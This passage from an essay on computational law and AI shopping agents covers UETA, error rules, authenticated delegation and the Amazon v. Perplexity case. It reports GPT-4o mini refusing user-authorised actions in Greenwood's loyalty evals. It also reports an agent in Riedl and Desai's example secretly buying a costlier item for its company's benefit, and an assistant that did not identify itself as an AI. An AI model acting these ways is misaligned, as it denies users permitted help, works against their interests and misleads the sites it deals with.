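3. People invent things. If a champion at the board game go changed the rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edge of the board, the champion would easily beat the best program until it had retrained.

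The sample-size figure now looks too high. AutoLAW could work with an average of about 112 examples per passage, and as few as 26 for some, because its underlying model had already learned legal language from other texts. Fagan's point about change holds up better. A list of the passages that judges quoted most in the past can't include one from last week's decision, however good the model is.

In the essay, Fagan mainly replies to philosophers who feared that technology would take over human life, and predicts that machines will do well in "closed" areas of law, where the rules and their setting are stable. Legislators can also close an area deliberately. For example, replacing "reasonable" with a list of heaters would make the benefit much easier to predict and automate. Fagan treats how far to do this as a question for law, while Hildebrandt fears that legislators will do it to suit the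 software.

Some people outside the MIT program want to go much further. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) criticises Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie's book *The Legal Singularity* (2023), calling it the most developed plan for reorganising law around computer specifications and real-time prediction. Aidid and Alarie class Hildebrandt and Markou among the "essentialist" critics. Mahari has the more modest aim of extending what lawyers can do.

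### Why tax works, and whether language models change that

The kind of compliance software Genesereth describes still works best in a few areas. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tax software its clearest success so far. The inputs are mostly numbers, the reasoning is mostly arithmetic, the facts are already in digital form, and each piece of evidence can be traced to a document. People who cheat mostly do so before the calculation starts, for example by recording a holiday as a business trip, so the software calculates correctly from false inputs and produces the wrong tax.

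Other areas lag behind partly because translating law into formal logic is slow and needs an expert. Wiles tested whether a language model could do it by giving the January 2024 version of GPT-4 four short rules in English. Three of the four translations ran and looked right but were wrong.

One rule required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. GPT-4's code measured distance along the ground, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would have counted as zero kilometres away. Under another rule, when a manager has a duty to do something, the manager's secretary must write it in the diary, but the code never checked whether the person was a manager. GPT-4's comment beside one test stated that Dave was not a manager and that Laura therefore had no duty, yet the code gave Laura the duty anyway.

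Wiles accepted all three translations at the time and found the errors only while preparing the paper. The test was tiny, with one session and one judge, and used a model that is now nearly three years old. Wiles expects newer models to translate better, and they should make far fewer mistakes like the one about the satellite. Faster translation could well let people code many rules that are simple enough but that nobody has had time to write out, though the county would still have to decide what "reasonable" should mean.

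Instead of turning the rule into code, the county could have a language model read the rule and each application directly. The model could take the child's asthma into account even if no one had planned for it. But Wiles points out that language models interpret legal text as opaquely as people do, whereas formal rules leave a record of which rule applied to which facts. A family could use that record in an appeal.

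Wiles recommends that models draft the formal rules and that people check the drafts against test cases. The test cases need checking too. To write a test for the household with the stove, someone first has to decide whether the county should pay.

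## From automated transactions to AI agents

By 2021 Greenwood was working on the law of software that acts on people's behalf, as well as software that applies rules to them, such as the county's heating software. He took part in the debate over two new Wyoming laws.

In April that year Greenwood wrote about Wyoming's Digital Identity Act, which defines a personal digital identity as a digital representation that a person controls and intentionally acts through. In June Greenwood published testimony, "Human Control of Algorithmic Legal Entities", on the state's legislation allowing decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that run partly on smart contracts, to form limited liability companies. The identity law ties a digital act to a person, but the person responsible can be harder to find when smart contracts run a company.

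People also act through organisations. California's privacy law lets consumers appoint an authorised agent to ask a business for their data or have it deleted. Consumer Reports, the product-testing nonprofit, developed the Data Rights Protocol as a standard format for these requests. Before a business hands anything over, it has to know that the agent represents the consumer. A shop has much the same problem when someone uses software to buy something. Consumer Reports later took up that subject with Greenwood's program and CodeX at a Stanford workshop in April 2025. Greenwood described the workshop in Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*.

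Greenwood leads a CodeX project on AI agents that carry out transactions. CodeX lists the project without endorsing it. Stanford Law School's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* gives its three hypotheses:

1. Existing law on electronic agents and automated transactions, including UETA (the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model state law) and the federal ESIGN Act, "can easily be leveraged" to deal with many of the main problems that AI agents raise.
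2. Research should concentrate on transactions between a user and a third party. Many current and near-term uses of agents are of this kind, and it is where these laws have "forgotten value".
3. A standard interface for agents, based on the principles of those laws, would be a simple way to attribute an agent's actions to a legal party, who could then answer for any harm.

### What the 1999 law covers

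The first hypothesis is Greenwood's central claim, and it depends mostly on UETA. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the act. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing each step. An AI agent that shops easily fits this definition.

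The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, gives the example in its comments of a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer. If both computers are working within limits their owners set, the deal can go through without anyone reviewing it. The drafters regard the program as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. A machine's actions therefore bind its user even without that review.

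The rule on attribution is looser. As Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* summarizes it, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and anyone can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. If a customer denied sending an order, for example, the shop could cite the login and the stored card as evidence.

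UETA is good evidence for part of Greenwood's claim, since it removes the argument that a contract fails because software made it. But the drafters stressed that UETA is "NOT a general contracting statute". It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and it leaves much of the law of attribution and mistake to other sources. It is therefore more useful for deciding whether an agent can make a contract than for deciding what happens when the agent makes a bad one.

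Some lawyers doubt that laws written for simpler programs can work for AI agents at all. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* argues that commerce law assumes human actors making conscious decisions, and that agents break every assumption it rests on. This is too strong, given the carmaker's computer. But someone at the carmaker had set limits for that computer, such as when to reorder and how much, whereas an AI agent told to "find me a decent kettle" has to decide many things that nobody specified.

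The drafters based the act on programs that follow preset instructions, but wrote that agents might one day learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Courts could then interpret the definition to take account of this. That leaves room for AI agents in the act, but gives judges little help in deciding a particular dispute.

### Ten kettles instead of one

Suppose Ana asks a shopping agent for one $30 kettle. The agent mistakenly orders ten from an online store, whose software accepts the order and charges her $300.

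The contract binds Ana, at least to begin with. The agent can't owe the store anything because it is not a legal person, and under UETA it is her tool. But the company that provides the agent may be liable to her. *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a three-part 2025 series by technology lawyer Diana Stern and Greenwood, points out that a court might treat this company as Ana's legal agent, much like a real estate agent acting for a house buyer. The company would then owe her a fiduciary duty, and she might recover her loss from it. Stern and Greenwood expect a court to look at how Ana set up the agent and what terms she accepted.

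Whether Ana can undo the order itself depends on UETA's error rule, which the Massachusetts General Court enacted as *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*. The rule covers a mistake an individual makes while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person".

It clearly applies if Ana shops without an AI agent, types 10 instead of 1 at the store's checkout, and gets no chance to correct it. She made the error, and the checkout is the store's electronic agent. She can undo the order if she tells the store promptly once she learns of the mistake, takes reasonable steps to return the kettles, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The store can't remove this right through its terms.

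The rule's wording fits badly when Ana's shopping agent, software acting for her, makes the mistake instead of Ana herself. Read literally, the rule does not let her undo the order, even if the store had no confirmation page.

Stern and Greenwood read the rule more broadly, saying that customers can reverse a transaction if the shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which Greenwood co-wrote, stays closer to the statute and describes relief for an individual who errs while interacting with an electronic agent. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) is more cautious than the 2025 series. It says the rule "may" give the user a right to back out, depending on the state and the transaction, but still ties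 that right to the shopping agent's failure to ask for confirmation.

On the wide reading, the store has to take back the kettles because another company's software lacked a confirmation step, a flaw the store could neither see nor fix. On the narrow reading, the store can keep the sale, and Ana has to pursue the agent's provider. One argument for the wide reading is that the provider runs the agent, so it is really "another person's" software. That might help if Ana had accidentally typed 10 into the agent's chat window, but it doesn't help much when she asked for one kettle and the software got it wrong.

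Another part of the rule, which isn't limited to errors that an individual makes, might help Ana. Suppose she and the store had agreed that the store would check with her before accepting any agent's order over $100. If she followed the procedure but the store skipped its check, and the check would have caught the mistake, she could undo the order. But few shoppers have such an agreement with a store.

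Failing that, Ana can turn to the ordinary law of mistake, which Maine's version names as a fallback (Maine Legislature, *Effect of change or error*). Stern and Greenwood take their test for mistake from the Restatement, an influential summary of US contract law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption and have a material effect that hurts Ana, and she must not bear the risk of it. The store must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the order would be unconscionable.

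Ten kettles might be for an office, so the store would have little reason to suspect a mistake. The customer has a stronger case in Stern and Greenwood's example, where an agent books a hotel in Paris, France, for someone attending a conference in Paris, Texas, and leaves the hotel a note mentioning the Texas conference. The store's ordinary returns policy would probably settle the matter for kettles, but the law is more important for purchases like non-refundable flights.

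### Confirmation steps, logs and contract terms

Most of these problems disappear if the agent shows Ana "10 kettles, $300" and waits for her approval. Stern and Greenwood recommend this step however courts interpret the error rule. A customer who could have corrected the order and didn't has arguably adopted it. They leave open how much time she should get to review the order.

In the last part of the series, Greenwood and Stern admit that human review has drawbacks. People often click "I agree" without reading, and an agent that keeps stopping to ask saves its user little time. The two propose that users set clear limits at the start, as bank customers do when they authorise payments, and that the agent check each planned purchase against those limits and the seller's terms. A log would record what the user had authorised and what the agent did.

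They also propose a shared library of standard terms for agents' purchases, like the Creative Commons licences, and terms of service in a format that software can read. These would save agents from interpreting a different contract at every shop. Greenwood and Stern acknowledge that terms of service are often long and ambiguous, so words such as "reasonable" would still cause trouble.

In March 2025, Andor Kesselman and Greenwood built some of this into a demonstration called *UETA Agent*. It simulates a seller with a product catalogue, an agent that places random orders from a digital wallet, and a dashboard where a person can approve held orders or reverse faulty ones. Each order has a one in ten chance of being held for approval. Both sides can keep logs.

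Random review of this kind catches few errors. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders and gets 20 of them (2%) wrong. The system would hold about 100 orders for review, and on average only two of those would be wrong. Even if the reviewer never missed a mistake, the other 18 bad orders would go through, and the reviewer would have checked 98 good ones. There is about a one in eight chance that the review would catch none of the 20.

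A higher error rate doesn't change the proportion of bad orders the reviewer sees. At 5%, the reviewer would see about five of 50 bad orders. Holding any order whose quantity differs from what the user asked for would work better. It would stop Ana's order every time, though it would miss an order for the wrong kind of kettle. The random check seems to be a placeholder, because the project lists "improved detection mechanisms" as future work.

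### Proving that an agent has permission

A confirmation page protects Ana, but the store can't tell from it whether the software at its checkout represents her. Authenticated delegation, as South and colleagues propose it, is meant to let a third party such as the store verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted what the agent is trying to do.

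The scheme extends two standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar app read a traveller's bookings from an airline without the traveller's password. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth 2.0 to confirm who the user is, and many sites use it to let people log in with an account from another site.

Ana would first log in with an identity provider such as Google and register her agent there. She would then sign a delegation token, a kind of digital permission slip. It refers to two other tokens, the ordinary one that identifies her and a new one that identifies the agent. The delegation token can set limits and an expiry time, and Ana can revoke it. The store would check that all three tokens match before letting the agent in.

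The store's software could refuse the order for ten kettles if Ana's token allowed only one, for up to $40. But if the token allowed $500 of kitchenware, the mistaken order would pass every check. Authenticated delegation proves what the user authorised, so it prevents a mistake only if the user's limits rule it out.

In South and colleagues' proposal, users state those limits in plain language, a language model turns them into formal rules, and the users approve the result. They warn that users may miss errors in the translation, and that too many approval requests lead people to grant permission without looking. They consider limits written in natural language too imprecise to enforce on their own, and would rely mainly on fixed limits on which accounts, files and services the agent can reach.

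The scheme also creates a privacy risk, because an identity provider that handles every login could see where Ana's agent goes and build a profile of her. South and colleagues suggest giving her a different pseudonym at each site, or using credentials that don't go through a central provider, though both add work.

The legal benefit comes from apparent authority, a doctrine that can make a principal responsible for what an agent does if a third party reasonably believes the principal authorised it, even when the principal didn't. This protects stores, but it leaves courts to decide afterwards whether the belief was reasonable. A delegation token lets the store check the agent's authority beforehand. South and colleagues also compare the scheme to the agreed security procedure in UETA's error rule, which would give Ana a stronger claim against a store that had agreed to check her token and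 didn't.

### Whose interests the agent serves

An AI agent can stay within its permissions and still act against its user's interests. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, and Deven Desai, a law professor, give an example in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). A user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, but buys the $450 one because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

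UETA doesn't help this user, because the contract is valid and nobody made an error. Desai and Riedl therefore draw on agency law, which governs people who act for others. They also look to software design, since an agent can do only what the interfaces it connects to allow. A shop's interface could cap the size of an order, for instance, but couldn't reveal that a cheaper offer existed elsewhere.

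Agency law also has problems when applied to AI agents. *AI agent agency*, a paper on comparing them with human agents, argues that the companies that train, host and provide a model all shape what it does, in ways the user can't control. An AI agent with undivided loyalty to the user would have to override these companies' safeguards, some of which protect other people.

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood instead asks providers to accept particular duties by contract. In April 2026 Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none included a duty of loyalty. All four put the risk of relying on the system largely on the user. A company that builds a shopping agent on one of these models could still promise, for example, that undisclosed commissions will never affect its recommendations.

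Greenwood points to software for law firms as evidence that companies might agree. Under a line of US cases that began with *United States v. Kovel* in 1961, a lawyer can share a client's secrets with an outside helper without losing legal privilege if the helper acts as the lawyer's agent and the lawyer needs the help. Software companies that want law firms as customers therefore often agree to act as agents in a limited role. Ordinary shoppers don't have that leverage. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) recommends a duty of loyalty for companies whose agents serve consumers, particularly in areas such as finance and health care.

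Greenwood also wrote 47 scenarios to test whether a model meets such commitments. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with the duties included in its instructions, offered the user a chance to confirm or correct in all 47. A second model judged each full response against the expected standard and passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In most of the failures, GPT-4o mini refused something the user had authorised.

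The results provide little evidence about loyalty under pressure, because only three scenarios tested a conflict of interest. GPT-4o mini is also an old, small model, and it only wrote replies, without making any purchases. The confirmation test can pass a reply for containing the right kind of phrase, so it doesn't distinguish a useful question from a needless one. Greenwood presents the figures as a baseline for testing real agents, and anyone can rerun the code.

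### Payment protocols and the Amazon case

By 2026 large companies were building their own standards for AI agents that make payments. The Future of Privacy Forum lists several, including Google's agent payments protocol, and explains that sellers can learn the limits of an agent's authority through such protocols. *The Agentic Commerce Frontier*, an industry newsletter, reported in April that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined the technical council of another protocol, UCP. These protocols are close to what Greenwood called for in his third hypothesis, but because several are in use, there isn't yet one standard interface.

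Card companies may also settle some disputes before anyone invokes UETA. According to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, American Express became the first card network to launch purchase protection for agents' orders in April 2026. If a card company refunded Ana for the nine extra kettles, she wouldn't need to know whose electronic agent had made the mistake.

That summer a US appeals court decided the related question of who is using a website when an agent shops on it. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop from a user's password-protected Amazon account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant broke its terms of service and didn't identify itself as an AI agent. In March a district court ordered Perplexity to keep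 the assistant off Amazon, because the users' permission didn't count as Amazon's permission.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon argued that this made Perplexity responsible for what the assistant did. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it also held that an AI agent is not a person under the statute. The court found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what agents do.

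This resembles UETA's treatment of an agent as its user's tool, and to that extent supports Greenwood. But the court was interpreting a different law, early in the case and on the facts of one product. It did not decide who pays when an agent orders ten kettles. A software industry association backed Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for it, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

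The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* predicts that companies will rely more on their terms of service to control agents. To enforce a ban on agents, a shop must be able to tell them from customers. Authenticated delegation would make that easier, so a shop could block an agent that identified itself while letting in one that posed as its user.
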